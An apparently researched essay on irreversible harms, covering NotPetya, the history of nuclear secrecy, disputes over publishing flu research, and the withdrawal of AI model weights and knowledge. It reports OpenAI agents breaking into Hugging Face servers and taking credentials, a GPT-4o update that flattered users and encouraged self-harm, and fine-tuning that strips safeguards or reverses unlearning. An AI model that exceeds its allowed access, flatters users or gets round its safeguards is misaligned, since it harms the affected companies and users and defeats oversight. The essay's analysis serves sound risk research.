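| The whole business fully online | Three months | Infosecurity Magazine (2025) |

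Estimates of the attack's cost also vary. Maersk told investors in August 2017 that it would cost $200 million to $300 million, and the company's annual report narrowed this to $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2025 Banks put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. His figure deserves more caution because he gave it in a conference talk eight years after the attack, while the lower one comes from Maersk's financial reporting.

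Andy Powell, Maersk's information security chief, told a conference that the attack had left more than 1,000 applications "totally unrecoverable", although the chief executive had said that no data was lost. Both statements can be true if staff replaced the ruined programs and loaded the old data from backups. The delivery company TNT may have fared worse. Three weeks after the attack, its owner, FedEx (2017), warned that TNT might never restore all its systems or recover all the critical business data that the malware had encrypted.

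Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that customers of the affected companies also lost money, which made the total fall in profits four times as large as the initial one. These customers were more likely afterwards to find other suppliers and to end their relationships with the companies that the malware had hit. This small part of the damage remained after engineers had repaired the computers.

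Maersk's fast recovery is encouraging, but it relied on outside help. Its chairman said that reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers took ten days instead of the usual six months, CIO Dive reports. Maersk had 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, and it borrowed specialists from companies that had escaped the attack. If an AI-assisted attack disabled several hundred companies of Maersk's size at once, they couldn't all hire the same people. Each company's systems could still be repaired, but some companies might go bankrupt before help arrived.

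Heavy equipment takes longer to replace than computers. Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to users, and manufacturers must design each one for its site, as Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* explains. In 2010 an American buyer typically waited 5 to 16 months for one, according to Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. By the second quarter of 2025 the average wait was 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for transformers that connect generators to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. One American factory quoted a five-year wait, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the US government on infrastructure.

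These are waiting times for ordinary orders. After an attack, a utility might use a spare or persuade another buyer to give up its place in the queue, so replacing one transformer could take much less than two and a half years. Replacing fifty at once could take longer, because the factories already have more orders than they can fill. Whether such a blackout is irreversible depends on the time scale. This also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act includes irreversibility as a criterion for disruptions of critical infrastructure.

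### Harm that spreads by itself

When a factory leaks poison, closing the valve stops the release, although the poison already outside may keep doing damage. NotPetya was harder to stop because every infected network could infect others. Removing the malware from the tax software that first spread it would not have helped a company that already had it. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. The rest fell on companies elsewhere, and economists at the New York Federal Reserve describe this spread as inadvertent in Liberty Street Economics.

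A contagious virus behaves in the same way. Suppose each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days. One case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round, 50 days later. If police arrested the person who released the virus two days after the release, that would not prevent any of them. If doctors reduce the average to 0.8 new infections per person after the tenth round, the outbreak will die out, but those 1,024 cases will still lead to about 4,096 more. The total harm therefore depends on when people detect the outbreak and how quickly they can slow it.

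An infection is easier to remove from computers than from people, because engineers can disconnect and wipe a machine. Maersk shut down its entire network in six to eight hours, which no government could do to a city. People can sometimes eliminate a natural disease. Smallpox had its last natural case in 1977, but eliminating it took a vaccination campaign lasting many years, and the virus had no animal hosts in which to survive. If a virus also lived in wild birds, or an organism could grow in soil, vaccinating every person on Earth would leave the source in place. Biologists fear this could happen with mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells.

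## Informational irreversibility: why knowledge is hard to withdraw

Dangerous knowledge stored in a computer file can last without spreading. Someone can copy a weapon design to a drive, leave the drive in a drawer for ten years and still read the design. A virus, by contrast, has to keep spreading because patients recover or die, so it dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge still helps, but it won't eventually eliminate that knowledge.

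### How knowledge gets out of reach

In the earlier case, a user posted a method for making a known virus more dangerous. The post gives readers specific data, perhaps a genetic sequence, and a general idea of what to change. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) treats data and ideas as separate risks. Deleting the post removes the sequence, which few people could memorise, but a trained biologist can still remember the idea and perhaps develop it without the post.

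Once a file has been disclosed, copying it takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing to show that a copy was made. The website may have a record of 400 downloads, but not of who later forwarded or printed the file. The file alone may not be enough to carry out the method, since people learn some laboratory skills only by practice, but anyone who keeps a copy has time to learn them.

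Trying to withdraw the post can also call attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. One of his examples is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Even if the website's owner somehow deleted every copy and every reader forgot the method, another biologist could still work it out. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that attackers would have obtained without the publication, for example by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another.

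Rediscovery is easier than discovery because the second group knows that the thing can be done. Bostrom notes that demonstrating that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that others will try to copy it and succeed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that five laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance per year of working out a method while their staff doubt that it exists. The chance that none succeeds within ten years is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If news that the method works raises each laboratory's yearly chance to 6 per cent, even with no details leaked, the chance that none succeeds falls to 0.94^50, or about 5 per cent.

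In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, they wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that holding back part of the work was therefore futile. The students had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI had already built such a model.

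A leak also matters less if attackers would probably have found the method themselves. If they would have found it within two years, the leak brings the danger forward by at most two years, and an estimate of the lasting share should count only that difference. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state weapons laboratory might learn little from the virus post, while a small group with some training might learn a great deal.

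Researchers sometimes go further and argue that they may as well publish, since a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That seems right, because if everyone reasoned that a rival would publish anyway, the field would never withhold anything.

### One copy is enough

Knowledge is hard to withdraw because people must remove every copy of it, and it persists if even one survives.

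Suppose 20 research groups know a dangerous method, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. Each group looks trustworthy, because it would leak only about once a century. But over 20 years, the groups have 400 yearly opportunities to leak between them. If they behave independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99^400, or about 1.8 per cent.

Suppose the method has leaked and 1,000 copies exist. An agency tries to delete them all and has a 99 per cent chance of success with each copy. On average it misses ten, and the chance that it deletes them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. To have even odds of deleting them all, it would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of success with each copy.

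Independence is a strong assumption, though. Research groups in one field often follow the same rules and use the same software, so they may all be careful or all be careless. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and a careful group has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking each year while a careless one has a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of no leak in 20 years rises to about 34 per cent, because a careful field would keep the secret about two times in three and a careless one almost never. Anyone relying on secrecy therefore needs to know whether the field is careful or careless, which they can't work out from the average leak rate.

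Correlation can also make complete deletion more likely. If ten companies store all 1,000 copies, and each company has a 99 per cent chance of deleting everything it holds, the chance of complete removal is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. But 99 per cent could also be the average across 990 people who would always delete the file and ten who never would, which would make complete removal impossible. The second case seems more realistic for a weapon method, because the people who most want to use the method have the strongest reason to keep it.

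### Knowledge that loses its use

Knowledge can outlast the harm it makes possible. A burglar may remember an alarm code for the rest of his life, but it is useless to him once the owner changes the code. Knowledge is *perishable* if people can readily change whatever makes it useful, and *durable* if they can't or if the change would take many years.

Knowledge of software flaws is the standard example of knowledge that becomes less useful over time. Programmers can often write a repair, or *patch*, within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with several cases where defenders have a harder task.

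| What an attacker knows | What would make it useless | Why this is quick or slow |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch | Programmers can often write one in weeks and send it out over the internet |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | A different system of locks | Somebody has to replace the locks in each building |
| How to imitate an executive's voice on the telephone | People no longer trusting a familiar voice | The habit is useful and people have it everywhere |
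| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine or treatment | Scientists have found no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV |

People can try to undo the harm from a leak by withdrawing the knowledge, which the calculations above suggest will nearly always fail, or by making it useless. For a software flaw, q is close to 1 for a deadline of a few months, even though the chance of making every hacker forget the flaw is close to zero. For the virus method, q stays low until somebody develops a good defence. Whether a leak is practically irreversible therefore depends more on how long the defence would take than on how many copies exist.

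Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often more like voice imitation than like exploiting a software flaw, because AI can take a person's place in conversations, online banking and social media. Defenders would have to change social habits, which is slow and sometimes undesirable. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

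Even if publishing a model helps defenders to detect its output, as is often argued, some of that output may still escape detection. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that after a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Detection can also be impractical, because a system that recognised artificial voices might have to monitor everyone's telephone calls.

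### Model weights, private data and intimate images

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's own service. When outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way because it had published the weights. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them using or sharing their copies.

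People who have the weights can also change the model by switching off filters that came with it or by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further, usually briefly. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Stealing a model may produce fewer copies than publishing it. A government that stole a model might guard it closely to keep its advantage, but the developer couldn't make that government delete it. In either case, some of the model's abilities will stay dangerous longer than others. Its skill at finding software flaws becomes less useful as programmers fix the flaws it can find. Any help it can give with making biological viruses stays dangerous for as long as defences against those viruses are weak.

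Private data varies in the same way. A person can change a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. Old records can also become more dangerous over time. A joke about a minor politician may be harmless for years, then become dangerous if the politician gains power. Bostrom imagines how useful it would be for a twenty-first-century Stalin to search through citizens' emails and search queries, including those from before he took power.

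Partial withdrawal helps much more with intimate images than with weapons information. If 990 of 1,000 copies of a method for making a virus are removed, but one of the ten people who still have it wants to use it, the removal has achieved little. Much of the harm from an intimate image depends on how many people see it, so removing the same share of copies could prevent most future viewings. Complete withdrawal remains unlikely and somebody may post the image again, but the share of the harm that lasts can be much smaller.

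Open image models make this harder because people can use them to make new images after others take the old ones down. According to Casper and colleagues, modified versions of these models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Deleting knowledge from a model

A developer can remove knowledge from its own model without removing it from anywhere else. If it removes virology knowledge, for example, libraries still have virology textbooks, and other companies' models still have whatever they learned from such books. Conversely, a model can retain a person's address after a website deletes it.

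Removing knowledge from even one model is difficult because what it learned is spread across its weights and mixed with everything else, so an engineer can't find and delete it like a file. Researchers use *machine unlearning* to try to remove a chosen subject from a trained model, usually through more training, without damaging its other abilities. They then test the result by trying to bring the knowledge back.

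Attempts to recover knowledge that a language model has been trained to forget usually succeed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, finds that a common family of methods suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it, and that fine-tuning on harmless related text can be enough to revive it. Such tests need little data. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which tries to remove toxic language, tests models by fine-tuning them on ten examples of the unwanted text or on 1,000 ordinary examples. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) uses a few dozen examples to reverse the removal of deceptive behaviour, and calls current methods shallow.

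In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what ought to be an ideal version of unlearning by training a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the information back, which suggests that a model can learn to behave as if it lacks knowledge that is still in its weights. The removal lasted better when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate one that had been through unlearning. The new model learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones.

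A developer can also keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They wanted some of the models to know nothing about biology that might help with weapons. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage.

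The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original set by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on tests of general knowledge.

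O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Still, the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training material to be harder to get. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it, and that assembling truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

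The filtered models also did well when the question included a passage containing the answer. A model that has never learned a fact can still use it after finding it on the web. Another safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The paper argues that a model offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is a fair point if the hard part is finding the passage, but a weaker one if the person needs the model to explain it.

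In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data by individual token instead of by whole document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and were ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than models treated with a leading unlearning method. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

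Results from larger models are less clear. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. They also find that filtering works better against knowledge of a whole scientific field than against tendencies such as toxicity. Developers also have to filter before training. If they discover a danger after publishing the weights, they can train a safer replacement, but people can keep using the old model.

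### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also reached some internal data and credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system.

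Most of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company cancelled and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets. A stolen credential is knowledge that can be made useless, so it didn't matter whether a copy survived once the company had replaced it.

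The company had no such remedy for the internal data. Nobody could make it unread, and replacing it would not have made the original secret again. This part of the breach was an informational harm, though how much of the harm lasts depends on who has copies.

Hugging Face was luckier than most victims because it eventually learned who had broken in, and OpenAI had strong reasons to help. A model doesn't permanently learn what it reads during a task, because reading alone doesn't change its weights. The data survives in saved files and records, or in a later model if somebody trains it on them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. Those steps would have achieved little if outsiders had already downloaded the weights.

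A search for copies still had to extend beyond the two companies. OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, although they had only read from two of them. As of its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached data belonging to partners or customers. If they had, customers could replace an exposed password, but they couldn't make unpublished research secret again after a competitor had read it.

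## What the history of nuclear secrecy shows about containing knowledge

In January 1939 physicists in Europe and America learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that the split might release more neutrons, which would split more atoms in a chain reaction and make an enormously powerful bomb possible. Only two laboratories, one in Paris and one at Columbia University, were then testing for these extra neutrons. Szilard tried to keep the results secret, but both laboratories had published them by the spring.

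Governments have tried to contain nuclear knowledge ever since. Their record is hard to interpret because a country needs three things to build a bomb. It needs the *idea*, meaning the physical principles and the general design; the practical *skill* to turn a design into a working device; and *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the chain reaction takes place. If a country had the idea but failed to build a bomb because it had no plutonium, its failure isn't evidence that secrecy worked.

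### The physicists' own secrecy, 1939–1940

Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that as early as 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

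When Szilard raised the matter again at Columbia in 1939, the leading physicist there, Enrico Fermi, answered "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. By then Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers, but he now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

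Szilard and his friends then proposed a more careful scheme, in which physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr promised their support, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

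Joliot's group refused. Its members later recalled that they believed in open science and didn't expect everyone to obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They also feared losing money for research on nuclear power if others published first. Smyth gives a simpler explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945. He writes that Joliot apparently objected to one letter that an American journal had printed before all the Americans joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year. Szilard's attempt failed because one group refused, even though he had far fewer people to persuade than anyone trying to recall a file from the internet.

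Physicists censored themselves fairly completely from the middle of 1940, and some of what they held back was important. By then journals had published the discovery of fission and the approximate number of neutrons released per fission. They had not published the findings that reactors could make plutonium and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. The first finding led to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the second to the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. APS News (2024) reports that *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, in April 1946.

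It is hard to say whether this secrecy slowed Germany. Fermi also kept quiet about a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German physicists wrongly rejected carbon and relied on scarce heavy water, so his result might have helped them. But Germany decided in about October 1941 not to attempt a project on the American scale, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. A better reactor would probably not have given Germany a bomb by 1945.

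### Wartime secrets and the Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, kept its work from the public but not from the Soviet Union. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) states that Soviet intelligence knew of Western research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb that the United States tested the next month.

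Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of some of the work, written by Henry Smyth, partly to inform public debate and partly to discourage lurid speculation. The first Soviet bomb designers read the Smyth Report, and a Russian version was available by late 1946. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, argues that publicity about basic physics and high-level decisions helped keep the engineering secret, because it drew attention away from the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) discuss this argument in their reviews of the book in *Roundtable Review 15-11*.

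The most useful disclosure about the atomic bomb was that it worked, which no censor could have hidden once it was used. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that before August 1945 the Soviet government did not believe a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it was, and the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority.

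Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb and tested theirs in August 1949, after four years of work, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Espionage probably saved them time. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, so the stolen information may have saved roughly two or three years. Such estimates rest on a guess about what Soviet physicists would have worked out for themselves.

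Soviet engineers took four years to copy a bomb from a detailed description. One reason is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not teach a child to do it with a list of instructions. Fuchs could pass on measurements and drawings, but Soviet engineers still had to acquire the skills. Rindzevičiūtė quotes the historian Michael Gordin as observing that even the glue, washers and solder were different in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had to establish the properties of their own materials even when they had full American details.

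Missing skill was not the only reason the Soviet Union took four years. The war had devastated the country, which also had to create an industry to produce plutonium. Britain also tried to copy the American design after the war. Although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different bomb. A second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in 1952, had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet its first two tests failed. Dennis blames a lack of tacit knowledge, but adds that Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, which makes failure less surprising. None of these cases isolates the effect of skill, but together they make it hard to believe that good documents were enough.

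### Secrecy by law, and three young physicists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a special legal category, "restricted data", for information about nuclear weapons, fissile material and nuclear energy. According to D'Agostino (2021), the reasoning was that the bomb posed such a singular threat to humanity that ordinary secrecy law would not be enough. Under the Act, information about weapon design is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

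The law could punish people for spreading a bomb design but couldn't prevent them from working one out themselves. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began testing how hard it would be to work one out. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as weapons designers for the "Nth country", officials' term at the time for the unknown next state that might build a bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

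The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the Nth Country Experiment. The three men could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but not classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. They chose the harder of the two known approaches, partly because the problem appealed to them more. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

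Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Experts later told them that it would have produced an explosion on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to Wellerstein's summary in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the official conclusion was that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapon design.

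That conclusion applies only to design, since nobody built the bomb. James Frank, who edited the report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on reactors and explosives. The government classified their work anyway, and its reviewers have withheld even the list of public sources the physicists used. This secrecy may still slow down somebody less able, who would have to find the same sources unaided.

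### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist and activist with little training in physics. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb's central concept.

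The Department of Energy went to court, and a judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional. According to MacKenzie, the lawsuit drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, and turned collecting such information into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed 1956 report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. By the late 1980s there was a coffee-table book on the subject. Even so, the practical damage was probably small, because anyone who wanted to use the information would first have needed an ordinary atomic bomb and the fissile material to make it.

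### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan spread knowledge of how to make fissile material. In the 1970s he did work for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium, and took its methods home to Pakistan. He later supplied other governments, including Libya's. His case shows that the barriers of knowledge and material are connected, because a country with a stolen design for enrichment equipment can eventually make fissile material.

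Dennis, who relies on press reports for much of this history, doubts that such transfers help much. China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this barely sped up Pakistan's programme, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. But he doesn't say how long they would have taken without China's help, and having enriched uranium for two bombs would have spared them the most expensive part of the work.

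Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated it, because the country's armed forces already owned advanced Western weapons that nobody there could use. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, so his doubt was never tested. Other buyers have looked for people as well as equipment. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers, which is a more direct way of acquiring tacit knowledge than buying blueprints.

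### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

If bombs depend on skills that people cannot write down, the world might lose those skills. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could in this sense be partly "uninvented". Textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice. If governments stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the last people with experience would die. A government that later wanted a bomb would have the documents but would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

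The argument draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that computer models could not replace their judgement, which few people had. Dennis says that the United States had only 50 such people at the height of the Cold War and that each took about ten years to train. Some older designers recalled that senior staff left towards the end of a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, and that the younger staff came to trust their calculations too much. A later test showed that the younger staff had badly underestimated how some weapons changed with age. Gusterson (2005) describes similar anxiety after American testing ended in the 1990s, when even replacing the glue in an old weapon could frighten its designers.

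In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank to refurbish old warheads, but it had stopped making the material years earlier. The original plant was gone, most of the staff had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers struggled for several years to reproduce Fogbank, partly because an impurity in the old ingredients turned out to matter. The original makers had not known this, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

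Fogbank supports the claim that skill decays, but it is weaker evidence for uninvention. The engineers eventually succeeded in making it again, with a large budget and a weapons industry that had never closed. A disarmed country would lack those advantages, but it might not need Fogbank, since the material is used in sophisticated modern warheads and the first atomic bombs worked without it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people will go on knowing that a bomb is possible, and that they can learn some of the relevant skills in the nuclear power industry or in conventional weapons work. They also concede that a government that wanted only a crude device might skip much of what earlier programmes did, as South Africa to some extent did. The Nth Country experiment strengthens this last objection, because its physicists produced a credible first design in far less time than it takes to train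 a professional designer. Uninvention therefore seems more plausible for a modern arsenal than for a single crude bomb.

Another objection is that technology can replace skill. Dennis points out that copying DNA by a common method once required a technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. If the same happened to weapons work, the barrier would fall without anyone leaking anything. Iraq's experience before the 1991 Gulf War suggests this has limits, because its engineers bought advanced equipment and still needed time to learn to run it. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that won't stop a determined government.

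### Which barrier held

| What a bomb requires | What secrecy achieved | What else limited its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A few years' delay at most for the basic principles | Very little after Hiroshima |
| Skill | Some delay, mainly by keeping experienced people from helping other countries | Skill takes years to learn and decays without practice |
| Fissile material | Some delay, by hiding methods of production | High cost, export controls and inspections |

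The cost of fissile material helps explain why few countries built nuclear weapons, even though the idea was available to many. In the Nth Country report, producing plutonium was by far the largest expense, at about $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them, in the prices of the time. The Manhattan Project's plutonium site employed 45,000 construction workers at its peak. Factories are also much harder to hide than a few physicists working on a design. American intelligence monitored even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail.

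In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. By 1967 three capable postdoctoral researchers could design a weapon, so a lack of design knowledge can't explain the difference. Control of fissile material explains part of it, and so do the political decisions of many countries that could have built a bomb but chose not to. MacKenzie quotes the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's view that nuclear weapons will stop spreading only if governments believe they are safer without them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that making disarmament irreversible means dismantling the institutions, skills and materials behind the weapons, and changing how people think about them.

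Secrecy has therefore worked best as a way to gain time. It kept some important results out of print from 1940 until after the war, and it forced later programmes to repeat work that others had already done. None of these cases shows a government making a design principle secret again once it was public, and in the *Progressive* case the attempt made matters worse. Governments could still keep most people who had the idea from obtaining the material they needed to use it. This is possible only when the knowledge is useless without something scarce, expensive and hard to hide.

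## Attempts to withhold or withdraw findings in biology, cryptography and software

Most findings in biology and software can be used without a scarce input comparable to fissile material. A virus makes copies of itself once somebody has a working sample, and a program needs only a computer. People trying to contain these findings have therefore depended on journals, courts and the goodwill of researchers. In most publicly known cases, they delayed the spread of the findings by months or a few years.

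### Influenza and the journals

In October 2005 American government scientists reported in *Science* that they had rebuilt the influenza virus of 1918, which killed an estimated 50 million people and later died out. *Nature* published the last part of its genetic sequence the same week. Shortly before publication, the US health department had asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the work. The panel supported publication, so the attempt at containment ended quickly. Two prominent technologists, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, protested in the *New York Times* that the sequence was in effect the design of a weapon.

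There is no public evidence that anyone has used it as one. The virus itself is still hard to get, and Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, notes that US law controls possession and transfer of the reconstructed strain. Defences may also have improved by chance. In 2010 Medina and colleagues reported that a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice from the 1918 virus.

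Earlier in 2005 the health department had asked another journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to print a mathematical study of how a toxin could spread through the American milk supply. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journal went ahead, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open research makes people safer in the end. The request delayed publication by a few weeks.

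The dispute over H5N1 bird flu lasted much longer. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. That December all 23 members of the NSABB voted to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without certain details. Researchers who needed those details would be able to ask for them.

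The board had no legal power over either journal. Both agreed anyway, but *Science* insisted that the government first produce a written plan for getting the details to every responsible scientist who asked. Nobody managed to write one. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no agency would take on the job and that no good international system existed for it. Even if an agency had volunteered, the details would probably have leaked eventually, since several hundred approved readers would have had them.

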